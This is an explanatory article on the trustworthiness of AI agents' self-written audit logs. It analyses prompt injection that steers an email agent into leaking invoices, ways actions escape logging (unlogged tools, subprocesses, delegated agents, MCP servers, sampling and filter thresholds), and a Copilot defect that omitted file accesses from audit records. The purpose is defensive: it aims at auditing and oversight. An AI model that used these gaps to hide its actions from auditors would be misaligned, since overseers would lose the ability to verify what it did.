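# Can an AI agent's own audit log be trusted? In-process logging under prompt injection and software faults

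## What an AI agent's audit log is and who writes it

An audit log is a chronological record of a system's actions that lets someone later establish what happened, when, and on whose authority. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as reading files, sending emails or running commands. Agents need audit logs for the same reasons that banks and hospitals do, and many agent products offer one, but whether the log can be trusted depends on who writes it.

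On an ordinary computer, the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, writes the audit trail, and the programs under audit cannot change it. Agents mostly lack this arrangement. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and judged 65 of them missing. Tamper-proof audit is one of these, because the agent writes its own log. Most of the verdicts rest on documentation and source code, since the experiments covered only 25 mechanisms. However, *Hearsay* (2026), a separate survey of sixteen deployed frameworks, supports the finding about who writes the log, as it found no writer in any of them besides the program that runs the agent.

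### One run, from request to record

Suppose a clerk in the accounts office of a small company asks an AI agent to read a folder of unpaid invoices and email each customer a reminder. The agent relies mainly on two programs, a language model and a harness. The language model usually runs on its provider's servers and only produces text. The *harness* runs the agent by calling the model and carrying out the actions the model requests, and it usually writes the log. It runs as a *process*, a running program with its own memory. Its *permissions* are what the operating system or an outside service allows it to do. In this example, it is allowed to read the invoice folder and send mail from the company's account.

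Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, set out the loop that such agents run. With the clerk's request and a typical log, it goes like this:

1. The harness puts the request, its standing instructions and a description of each tool into one list of messages and sends the list to the model. It may write a first record here, with the full prompt.
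2. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request such as "read invoice 14" or "send this text to this address". So far nothing has changed anywhere except in the harness's memory.
3. The harness parses the reply and checks the call against whatever rules it has. It can now record the proposed call and the decision, before anything runs.
4. The harness carries out the call. For a reminder, it connects to the mail provider and hands over recipient, subject and text.
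5. The provider accepts the message and delivers it. This is the *effect*, a change or disclosure in the world outside the agent. The provider's own server writes a record of it.
6. The provider's answer comes back to the harness, which records that the call has finished, adds the result to the message list and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

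The harness process writes every record in this run except the one in step 5, which comes from the mail provider and can be quite detailed. *The Audit Trail Mismatch* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a provider's log with a message ID, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the time of sending. The post also separates three facts that a reviewer has to recover together: the user's request, the agent's choice of how to meet it, and the operation the tool carried out. The mail provider can record only the operation, so the reviewer depends on the harness for the other two.

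### How developers build these logs today

An *in-process log* is a log written by code inside the harness process, with the harness's permissions. Developers can add one in several ways. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, uses callbacks. The developer registers a function, and the framework runs it at set moments. According to LangChain's *Callbacks*, these include when a tool starts, ends or fails. A tracing library does much the same without the developer having to write the function. The one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, is on by default, but developers can turn it off. According to OpenAI's *Processors*, a reference page with the library's source code, a background thread in the agent's own process holds the records in memory and sends them off in batches. The simplest method is to have the harness add one line of JSON, a plain-text data format,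 to a file on disk for each event.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package of the same name, from the University of California, Berkeley, that combines these techniques. The package replaces each of the agent's public methods with a wrapper that takes the same arguments. The wrapper writes a start record with the method's name, a summary of the arguments and the time. It then runs the original method and writes a completion record with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper writes an error record and passes the error on. The developer does not have to change the agent's code. The package also patches common web and database libraries to record calls to outside services, and it stores the model's reasoning separately where the output marks it. Method calls and reasoning go to a JSON file. Calls to outside services go mainly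 to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software.

AgentTrace's log file is append-only in the sense that AgentTrace itself only adds to it. The paper describes no seal on the file and no separate owner, so nothing in the design stops other code in the same process from editing it. If the logging code fails, the agent carries on without the record. The paper claims low overhead but reports no measurement of it, or of what share of an agent's actions the log records.

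Solace Agent Mesh, a platform on which several agents can work together, has a log designed for audit from the start. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes a design in which each of the clerk's reminders produces two records. The platform writes the first when it decides whether the clerk's role permits use of the email tool. It writes the second after the tool returns, recording the user, agent, tool, session, duration and any error. A counter in each record shows the order of events within one process. The log omits tool arguments, prompts and model replies to keep customers' data from spreading into it. This is a sensible privacy choice, but it means the log can show that the agent sent an email for this clerk at 10:14 without showing who received it.

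The records go to the process's ordinary log output, mixed in with operational messages. When the platform decides on access to a tool, it logs a refusal as a warning and a grant as a debug message. The audit records have no severity threshold of their own, so a component set to discard debug messages would presumably lose the record of each grant and keep only the one written after the tool returns. Solace acknowledges that the platform does not hash or seal the records, that an operator can disable them for individual components, and that keeping them unaltered depends on the outside store the operator sends them to.

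### Observability and audit

Much of this tooling comes from *observability*, the practice of monitoring and troubleshooting software through the data it produces. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a typical use, in which a developer reviews the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step on a dashboard. The person reading such a trace built the agent, or works with whoever did, and wants to find the fault. Nobody gains from a false record in this setting, and a missing one might mean an extra afternoon of debugging.

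An audit log has to be useful to people who disagree about what the agent did. Suppose a customer complains that the agent sent her invoice to a competitor, and the company denies it. The company runs the program that wrote the log, so one party to the dispute controls the source of the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, during the run and after it. A debugging trace may well be enough to reconstruct the actions, but verifying them also requires some reason to believe the trace.

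*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence", which seems too strong as a general rule. If the company's own log contains the email to the competitor, the log is evidence against the company no matter who wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) likewise allows that a single authenticated action can be enough to contradict a claim of good conduct. The criticism does apply when the company cites the absence of such a record as proof that it sent nothing.

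Infrastructure builders already treat audit logging as a separate requirement from everyday logging. ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for cloud infrastructure, calls for long retention and guaranteed delivery of audit logs and recommends write-once storage for them. It also notes that OpenTelemetry does not yet provide the delivery guarantees, which matters for any agent log that relies on OpenTelemetry. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise separates its guidance on immutable audit logs with cryptographic integrity from its advice on everyday logging.

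The cryptography uses two tools. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. As NIST, the US standards institute, defines it, the fingerprint has a fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same one. A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that data. Both tools help with integrity (the records have not changed) but not with completeness (every action is recorded). *Auditable Claims* argues that if an action never entered the log, all the signatures are still valid.

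### The case for logging inside the harness

The main reason to log from inside the harness is that some of the information exists nowhere else. For example, if the harness blocks an email because the address is not on an approved list, no message leaves the machine and the mail provider has nothing to record. Only the harness has the proposed call and the rule that stopped it, which may be the most useful record for someone investigating an attempted leak.

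The harness also has the arguments in readable form. It has the recipient, subject and text in memory before it encrypts the connection to the mail provider, whereas network monitoring equipment would capture little beyond the provider's address and some encrypted data. Similarly, AlSayyad and colleagues point out that tools that monitor an agent from the operating system record what the machine executed but have little to connect it with what the agent was trying to do. The Singapore guidance asks developers to log reasoning as well as actions, including the plans that the agent rejected, which have no effects for an outside observer to find.

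AgentTrace writes only two records for a typical successful call, and a developer can add a package like it on a laptop or in a rented container, where installing a monitor in the operating system may be impossible. These are also good reasons to observe from inside the harness, but they don't justify keeping the only copy of the record there.

### Five levels of attacker

How much a reader can rely on an in-process log depends on what an attacker controls. A *trust boundary* is a point in a system where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, which should check them. The attackers below are listed in order of how many trust boundaries they have crossed, and the level 5 attacker has crossed all of them.

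| Level | The attacker | In the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | supplies text | A customer hides a sentence addressed to the agent in an invoice. |
| 2 | steers tool calls | The model follows the sentence, and the harness emails other customers' invoices to a stranger. |
| 3 | runs code with the harness's permissions | The agent also has a tool for running commands, and the attacker's commands run under the account that owns the log file. |
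| 4 | controls the host | The attacker has administrator rights on the machine and can reach every program on it. |
| 5 | is the operator | The company itself would prefer that no record of a mistaken mailing existed. |

*Prompt injection* is text in the agent's input, written by an attacker, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is the step from level 1 to level 2. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email search that returns a message telling the agent to delete a project folder. The message should be treated as data, but it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's request, and the software enforces no trust boundary between them. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four agents they examined. If the model's next reply contains the deletion, the harness receives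 an ordinary tool call and runs it with the usual permissions. The attacker can therefore choose the agent's actions without changing any code, within the limits of the agent's tools and any checks on them.

At level 2 the harness still works. It sends an email that it should not have sent, and it accurately records sending it. The record can still mislead about who authorized the call, because it lists the call under the clerk's name although the clerk never asked for it. An investigator could find the stranger's address in a log with full arguments, but Solace's format leaves arguments out, so the record of the leak would look just like the record of an ordinary reminder.

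Whether the attacker gets to level 3 depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only read one folder and send mail, the attacker stays at level 2 unless those tools have a bug. If a tool runs commands, an attacker who steers the tool calls also chooses the commands. By default, these run with the same permissions as the harness, so the attacker can reach the log file and the logger's settings. The same is true of a tool that installs extensions or can write to files that the harness later loads as code. Such tools are common. Pirch and colleagues list shell commands among ordinary examples of tools, and the newest general-purpose agents can install third-party extensions or modify their own code.

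Restricting one tool may not help much. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, individual tools did their own access checks, so a limit on the file tool did not apply to the command tool. A sandbox around the whole agent protects the rest of the machine, but the attacker's commands still run inside it with the logger. To hold the attacker at level 2, the harness has to run commands in a separate process, under an account that can access neither the log nor the harness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports similar official advice: NIST's cybersecurity centre wants logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves.

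At level 4, the attacker can override every account on the machine, so a separate account there is no defence. Level 5 requires no break-in, because the company owns the harness, chooses its settings and holds any key that signs the records. In the clerk's run, the mail provider's record is the only one the company does not write.

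## What it takes to trust a log: true, complete and unaltered records

Suppose the clerk's agent sent payment reminders to three customers on Monday, and the company later gives an auditor the agent's log for that day. The auditor needs to know whether everything in the log happened, whether everything that happened is in the log, and whether anyone has changed the log since. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not help with the others.

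### Occurrence, completeness and integrity

*Occurrence* means that everything in the log happened as stated. *Completeness* means that every action that should be in the log is in it. *Integrity* means that the records have not changed since the recorder wrote them.

Each of these properties can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the agent has emailed Adams, Brown and Cole. If the harness writes "sent" before it connects to the mail provider, and the connection fails for a fourth email, to Davis, the log lists four emails when only three were sent. Occurrence fails, although no record is missing or altered. If instead the harness crashes after sending Cole's email but before recording it, the log lists only the first two emails. Both records are true and unaltered, but completeness fails because the third is missing.

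Integrity is harder to separate from truth, because changing a log usually makes it false. But suppose the harness recorded Brown's address wrongly and an administrator quietly corrected it. The log is now true and complete, but it lacks integrity. An auditor should still care, because the same access would have let the administrator change anything else in the log.

The first two terms come from financial auditing. The IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, the international standard on identifying risks of misstatement in company accounts, distinguishes several ways accounts can be wrong. In the Australian text (Federal Register of Legislation, 2020), occurrence means that "transactions and events that have been recorded or disclosed have occurred" and that they pertain to the company. Completeness means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded". Accuracy,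 meaning correct amounts and details, is a separate category. For an agent's log, it is simpler to count a wrong recipient as a failure of occurrence, because the email was never sent as recorded.

Auditors test the two properties in opposite directions. According to ACCA, a professional body for accountants, they test occurrence by starting from a ledger entry and looking for the invoice or dispatch note behind it, and completeness by starting from the underlying documents and looking for the entry. With the email agent, an auditor would trace log entries to the mail provider's records to test occurrence, and the provider's records to the log to test completeness. The completeness test has to start outside the log because a sample of log entries, however large, can't reveal an email that has no entry.

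Security engineers and accountants use "integrity" differently. NIST's glossary entry *data integrity* defines it as data not having been "altered in an unauthorized manner since it was created, transmitted, or stored". This is close to the definition above, but it allows authorized corrections. NIST also lists a definition of integrity as being "complete and unaltered", and ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, Singapore's version of the auditing standard, uses "integrity of information" to cover completeness, accuracy and validity. An accountant who reads that a product guarantees log integrity could reasonably conclude that no actions are missing from the log, when the vendor only meant that nobody can edit the entries unnoticed.

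Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that no check on a record alone can decide whether it is true. He took three synthetic records of decisions, such as the acceptance of a dataset item, and made 164 variants with one defect each. A standard format check rejected every variant that lacked a required property and none of the others. A false record passes all four of the mechanical checks he defines. The numbers don't carry over to agent logs, because he used records of institutional decisions and planted the defects himself. His argument still applies, since a well-formed entry for an email to Davis looks the same whether or not the email was sent.

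### Claims and verdicts

Completeness depends on what a log should contain, so nobody can test for it until someone has specified what belongs in the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, from October 2026, sets a similar requirement for claims that operators base on their logs. Before anyone reads a record, the claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it doesn't specify a policy, a period, records or a rule. The paper adapts these requirements from professional assurance, where practitioners check whether suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before accepting a job.

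For a claim that every action in some class met a policy, the paper allows three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each of those actions complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

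Without the verdict "undecidable", an auditor would have to count a lost record either for or against the company. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had already used a similar scheme for single actions in *Auditable Agents*. They proved that when the records omit a field on which a policy depends, nobody can decide from them whether the agent complied, however many events they contain. Their example is a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

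### Who can write what

The proofs in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* are based on a simple model of the people and programs that write records. The *audited party*, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may omit actions, but it never records one it did not take.

An *independent writer* is one the audited party doesn't control, such as a mail gateway run by another team (a separate server that all outgoing mail must pass through). It accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge its records. When it records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval is assumed in the model to be the account holder's own.

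In the model, a *world* is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves behind. The auditor has the records but does not know which world produced them. A decision rule, which uses only the records it reads, is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

### Two histories with the same log

The central result is a lemma: a sound rule cannot settle a claim if the auditor would read the same records whether the claim were true or false. Let R(w) be the records that the auditor reads in world w, and let V be the rule that turns records into a verdict. Suppose the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂, but R(w₁) = R(w₂). V depends only on the records, so V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)). "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

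Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email. In one case, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In the other, it also sends *c* without approval, and the harness leaves *c* out of its log. The auditor receives the same log, listing *a* and *b*, in both cases.

Missing fields cause the same trouble as missing entries. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a log that shows when an agent sent something and whether it had permission, but not what kind of data it sent. Such a log can't show whether the agent sent protected data outside the organization.

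The coverage corollary extends the lemma to every claim of this kind. It assumes that in any world, the agent could have taken one more action, in breach of the policy, without changing the independent records that the auditor reads. This is automatically so when the auditor has only the company's own log. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any world that could have produced the records in front of the auditor. If the claim is false in that world, "supported" would be a mistake.
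2. If the claim is true there, construct a second world that is identical except for one extra email that breaks the policy.
3. Let the harness omit the extra email. The model permits this, so the company's log is the same in both worlds.
4. By assumption, the independent records are also the same.
5. The claim is true in one world and false in the other, on identical records. By the lemma, the rule must return "undecidable".

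A sound rule therefore never returns "supported" under this assumption. The integrity corollary states that adding signatures, hash chains and checkpoints to the company's log makes no difference. A hash chain is a log in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, and a checkpoint is the log's length and latest fingerprint, stored with another party. The harness never recorded the extra email in the second world, so the signed entries, fingerprints and checkpoint are the same in both worlds, and all of them verify.

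Similarly, if the policy requires a person to approve each email's recipient and attachment, and only the agent's log contains the approval, the auditor can't rule out that nobody approved anything. The model's rule that the audited party never invents records covers only actions, so the log could contain an approval that no person gave.

Adding a second writer is the obvious way to avoid the proof's conclusion, but there may be others. The proof assumes only that a violating action could have gone unrecorded, and a developer might be able to rule that out by proving how the logging program behaves. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives such a proof for a framework called Agentic Redux. Whenever the framework approves, rejects or escalates a proposed action, the log grows by exactly one entry. No other step adds an entry, and existing entries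 never change. The theorem applies to programs that pass the framework's own type checks. An auditor would still need evidence that the company ran such a program unmodified and that the agent could not act without going through the approval step.

### Why one exception is enough

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. Suppose the policy requires a *grant* for every email, meaning a permission that a separate authorization server issues and records. The auditor finds an email in the gateway's log but no grant for it in the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period. The email was sent, because independent writers are accurate, and no grant was issued, because the server's log is complete. The claim that the email complied with the policy is therefore false in every world that fits the records, and "contradicted" is the correct verdict even if half the company's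 other records are missing.

The difference comes from the word "every" in the claim. Supporting the claim requires evidence about all the emails, including any that nobody has thought to look for, but one email is enough to contradict it. The company's own log can supply evidence of that email under the model's rule against invented actions.

Contradiction can still require a complete record, but only one. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant of permission, the log that should contain it has to be complete. A policy that banned all emails to outside addresses would avoid this requirement, because the email itself would be the violation.

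The corollaries give necessary conditions for support, so meeting them doesn't guarantee support. A gateway that records every email passing through it is little help if the agent can also send mail by another route.

### The March emails

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies these rules to a firm whose agent summarizes the documents in a folder and emails them. The records were invented for teaching, no agent was run, and the paper reports no test of the method. The case therefore illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show how often such situations arise.

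The firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, the paper narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses in March 2026 under version 3 of policy P-7. Each email must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. One grant may cover a batch of documents for one recipient. The rewritten claim is therefore weaker than the firm's public statement, which is useful for a buyer to know.

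Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes the first. The authorization server records grants in the second, which the firm's identity team exports. The mail gateway, which the IT department manages, records deliveries in the third and computes the fingerprint of each attachment itself. The paper evaluates the claim under five states of the evidence, A to E.

In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and allows email to any domain, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. A configuration contains no record of any email, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim about March is true.

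State B adds one email. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user, Alvarez, had approved a grant for a specific recipient and attachment. The agent's log refers to that grant, and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with the same fingerprint. These three separately written records match, so this email complied. The claim about March as a whole still requires a match for every other delivery.

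In state C, the agent emails an attachment to a press address on 6 March. Its log contains a confirmation from Alvarez's account in the chat interface but lists no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant that covers it. This contradicts the March claim, though the finding is narrow. Alvarez may well have clicked to confirm and intended to send the document, but a click in the agent's own interface is not the grant that P-7 requires.

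State D looks similar, but its verdict is undecidable. The log entry for another email names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but a person may have approved one during the lost hour, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

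State E is the most relevant to in-process logs. The firm supplies a signed, hash-chained agent log that verifies in full. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness does not record, or the log may have lost the entry. A person may also have used the same account, in which case the email falls outside the claim. With no checkpoint outside the firm, the auditor also can't rule out that someone rewrote the chain.

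The server has no grant for the fourth email, so it would be a violation if the agent sent it. Nobody can establish who did, so the verdict is undecidable. The email can't be shown to meet an easily overlooked part of the accountants' definition of occurrence, that the event must pertain to the entity under audit. The paper suggests having the gateway record which program sent each email. Giving the agent a mail account that no person uses should also help, and would probably take less work.

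### If the audited party can also invent records

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is hard to defend in general. A harness that writes "sent" before sending violates it by accident. In an experiment for *Hearsay*, a harness inserted sentences into its log that the model had never produced, and the log's hash chain still verified. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al., in which some respondents described colleagues falsifying records meant to provide accountability.

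The coverage and integrity corollaries still hold without the assumption. Their proofs require only that the harness can omit an action. If it can also invent actions, more worlds are possible, so support is no easier to establish.

Contradiction does become harder. In state C, the gateway shows that the email left the agent's account, but only the agent's own log entry ties it to the agent. If that entry could be false, a person might have sent the email while a faulty or compromised harness recorded it as the agent's. The auditor would then need the gateway to identify the sending program, as in state E. Treating such an entry as an admission will often be sensible, because a company has little reason to invent violations by its own agent. It is less safe if an attacker has run code with the harness's permissions (level 3), since that attacker may want to blame a clerk or hide a real leak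 among false ones.

Invented records do the most harm when a company claims that it did something. If the company claims that its agent sent all forty reminders, one false entry can hide a reminder that was never sent. The auditor has to trace each entry to the mail provider's record, which accountants call testing for occurrence.

### If the independent writer makes mistakes

Errors by the independent writer are more serious, because the auditor relies on its records to find either support or contradiction. If the gateway misses a delivery, an email sent without approval can be missing from both logs, and the auditor wrongly reports support. If the server loses the record of an approval that somebody gave, the auditor wrongly reports a violation. State D is safe only because the firm knows that an hour of the log is missing.

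How much this matters depends on why the company's log is incomplete. Suppose the gateway misses one email in 1,000 and the harness, for unrelated reasons, misses one in 100. About one email in 100,000 would then be absent from both logs. But if the harness selectively omits the emails that break the policy, about one in 1,000 of those emails would be absent from both. A fault that stops both recorders at once could make that share even larger.

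An auditor can check the second writer's record against a third writer's. For one set of runs, *Hearsay* compared its outside record of calls to the model with the model provider's stored copy, and the two matched exactly. The match is good evidence that the outside recorder was reliable for model calls in those runs, but it doesn't cover emails or other effects.

Independence also depends on whom the auditor suspects. In the March case, the identity team and the IT department keep the other two logs. That should be enough if the auditor suspects a faulty agent or the team that runs it, but not if the auditor suspects the firm itself (level 5), because the same management controls all three logs. A customer in a dispute with the firm would do better with records from an outside mail provider or from the recipient.

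### Is a signed log enough?

Companies often offer a signed, hash-chained log as a full audit trail, and it has some value because the signature commits the company to one version of events. If the harness truthfully recorded the press email on 6 March and an outsider stored a checkpoint that evening, the company could not delete the entry in April without being detected. This protection is useful because the company would have most reason to delete entries in the weeks after a complaint.

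Tamper-proofing a log does not help with an email that the harness never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore advises buyers who hear of "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write itself.

A signed log is no more complete than an unsigned log from the same harness would be. Defenders of signed logs can often fairly assume that an unmodified harness will record what it does, because it is ordinary software that is not designed to hide anything. But that assumption depends on the harness's code and how well somebody has tested it, and signing the log changes neither.

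Financial auditors have long received similar evidence from company managers, who sign statements, called written representations, that the accounts include every transaction, among other things. The Australian auditing standards board (AUASB) treats these statements as necessary evidence, but not sufficient on their own for any of the matters they cover. An auditor can likewise accept a signed agent log and hold the company to it, but still ask the mail provider how many emails went out.

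## Actions that never reach the log

A logger can work correctly and still miss an action, because it records only the events that someone connected it to. In the March case, this could explain why the fourth email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, even if nothing crashed and no one tampered with the log.

Two entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses from the US research non-profit MITRE, describe this kind of defect. *CWE-778*, "Insufficient Logging", applies when a security-critical event occurs and a product "either does not record the event or omits important details about the event". An unlogged email to a stranger fits this definition, as does a log entry that omits the recipient. *CWE-223*, "Omission of Security-relevant Information", is broader and covers any missing information needed to identify an attack or to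 tell whether an action is safe.

### Tools and code paths outside the logger

Suppose a developer gives the clerk's agent a second tool, for sending text messages. In some harnesses each tool has to write its own log records, and this developer forgets to add the code for that. The tool works and the model gets its results, but none of its uses are logged, with or without an attacker. An attacker who can steer tool calls (level 2) can exploit this by having the agent send customers' data by text message instead of email.

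The remedy is to run every tool through a single function in the harness. The function writes a record before each call and refuses any tool that isn't registered with it, so a new tool appears in the log from its first use even if its developer never thought about logging.

Ordinary software has the same problem when developers add features. CVELogic's *CWE-778*, a list of published vulnerabilities in this class, includes a 2025 case in Devolutions Remote Desktop Manager, a program for connecting to other computers. The program's autotyping feature allowed a signed-in user to use a stored password without leaving a log entry.

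Logging every tool call still isn't enough if some code can reach the mail provider without a tool call. LangChain's callbacks run when the framework starts a tool, so they would miss an email that a nightly job sends by calling the mail library directly. Retries are also easy to miss. If a connection times out, a mail function may retry automatically and report only the last attempt, although the first email may also have arrived. MITRE lists a similar defect, in which a product didn't log failed logins whenever a later attempt succeeded.

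AgentTrace narrows this gap by patching libraries, but calls through any other library still go unlogged. A level 2 attacker can make an unlogged call only if a tool leads to it, whereas a level 3 attacker can call the mail library from their own code. The last function that handles a message before it leaves the process should write the record, and only that function should be able to use the mail password. A level 3 attacker can probably read the password too, so a separate service, such as a gateway, has to hold it.

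### One record for many effects

When an agent uses a tool that runs commands, a single accurate log entry can cover any number of effects. The log might show that the agent ran a script called "send reminders" and that it finished without an error. That entry would be the same whether the script sent forty emails or sent one and deleted the invoice folder.

Bishop Fox, a security firm, gives the example of a tool that fetches web pages. If the log contains only the tool's name and a status, a harmless request for documentation and an attacker's request to an internal service produce identical lines. Recording the requested address would distinguish them. Recording a script's name helps less, because someone can change the script after it runs. MITRE illustrates a related mistake with a program that logs the file name a user typed, even if that name is only a link to another file. The log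 should contain the name of the file the program actually tried to open.

Any ordinary script causes this problem, even without an attacker. A level 2 attacker can exploit it by choosing the command, and may reach level 3 that way. The best defence is to give the agent narrow tools, such as one that sends a single email to a stated recipient. If the agent needs to run commands, the harness should record the full command and a fingerprint of every script it names. Records of the effects have to come from the systems where they occur, such as the mail server or the file system.

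### Subprocesses, other agents and MCP servers

When the agent runs a command, the harness usually starts a *subprocess*, a separate process with its own network connections. An in-process logger's wrappers and patched libraries exist only inside the harness, so if the subprocess sends an email, the harness can record only that it started the subprocess, what the subprocess printed and when it ended.

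Delegating to another agent has the same effect. The clerk's agent might ask a collections agent to contact Brown and get back the sentence "Brown has been reminded". The harness can record that sentence accurately, but a model wrote it, and any email would have gone out over the other agent's connection.

Both gaps occur in normal use. An attacker can exploit them at level 2 by steering the agent to run a program or delegate a task, and at level 3 by starting programs directly. A developer can close the subprocess gap by giving subprocesses no network access or passwords of their own, so that they have to send email through the mail function that writes records. A delegated agent needs its own recorder, and both agents' logs should carry the same run identifier so that an auditor can join them.

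The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, has made this kind of arrangement common. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, and it may run on another company's machine. The harness can log its request and the server's answer, but only the server can log what it did in between.

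Even if every server keeps a good log, the logs may not show how actions on different servers are connected. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, classified ten MCP risks by where developers can address them and tried out the classification on one company's file-transfer server. They consider a server's log reliable for its own process but unable to follow an attack across several servers. For example, an invoice server may record that the agent read invoice 14, and a mail server may record an email with an attachment, but neither record shows that the attachment was the invoice. The paper has only one case study, which is thin evidence for most claims about MCP, but this claim follows from the design, since a server doesn't receive the other servers' traffic.

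The ten risks come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Its entry *MCP08:2025* (2025) gives a checklist for missing audit records. The warning signs include tool calls and prompts that nobody captures or correlates, records without a user or a time, and logs stored only locally. The checklist is useful for reviewing a server, but it doesn't show how many servers have these faults.

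Under MCP, the model chooses a tool by reading a description that the server supplies, and Shen and colleagues note that most monitoring systems can't see this text. An attacker who controls the description (level 1) can influence which tool the agent uses, but a log of tool calls shows only the resulting choice. Even a routine update to the description can change the agent's behaviour for no apparent reason. The harness should save each description when it arrives and refer to that copy in the record of each call.

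### Sampling and filtering

Developers often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. This works for debugging, because a common fault will turn up in the sample sooner or later, but an auditor may be looking for a single email. If the logger keeps a random 10% of runs, it has a 90% chance of missing any one leak. Even with ten leaks in ten separate runs, the chance that all go unrecorded is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

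Filters discard records by a rule, which makes the gaps predictable. MITRE describes a storage service configured to log deletions but not reads or writes. Such a log would not show who copied the invoices. In another example, a program logs failed logins only after more than five attempts, so an attacker who knows the limit can stay within it. A level 2 attacker can do the same with an agent if, for example, the harness does not log emails below a certain size.

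A log can leak the data it holds, which is a good reason to filter it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41495* (2026) describes an MCP server, n8n-mcp, that wrote access tokens, customers' API keys and the contents of requests into its logs, even for requests it rejected. However, OWASP counts it as a warning sign if a team suppresses records broadly for privacy reasons instead of redacting them. For the clerk's agent, redaction could mean leaving out the text of each reminder but keeping the recipient, the time and the result.

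Sampling and filtering drop records by design, even without an attacker. Debugging traces can be sampled, but audit records never should be, and filters should remove sensitive fields rather than whole entries. The log should also record which filter was active, because the documentation may be wrong. OSV's *GHSA-f3jg-756w-gm35* (2026) reports that Gryph, a tool that logs agent activity, documented its default logging level as "minimal" when it was "standard", and that its filter for sensitive content also failed. The log held more than users expected, but the opposite mistake would leave them with less.

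### The Microsoft 365 Copilot defect

Some loggers appear to take their records from the model's answer instead of from the action. The record then depends on the form of the answer, which can vary between runs, so entries go missing by chance. Anyone who can influence the form can also make entries go missing deliberately, using only text (level 1). The problem is older than language models. MITRE lists a web proxy that failed to log requests written in an unusual form.

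Because of a defect, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes read a file and returned its contents without the audit log showing it. Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed this on 4 July 2025 while trying to produce audit records to test a feature his company was developing. He then found that a user could make it happen with any file just by asking for the answer in a certain form. Pistachio published his account in August as *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

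According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the Copilot audit event lacked the name of the file Copilot had accessed. This contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which already stated in July 2025 that the records include references to such files. The name was not in the ordinary file-access log either because, as Korman explains, when someone reads a file through Copilot, the system writes a Copilot record instead of the usual file-access event.

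The defect fits the second half of CWE-778, which covers events recorded without an important detail. The headline of heise's *AI assistant*, a German press report, misleadingly calls the logs "falsified", although nothing in them was untrue. In the terms of the previous section, the logs failed on completeness but not on occurrence. The symptom suggests that the software compiled its list of files from the finished answer, though this is an inference because Korman could see the log but not the code that wrote it.

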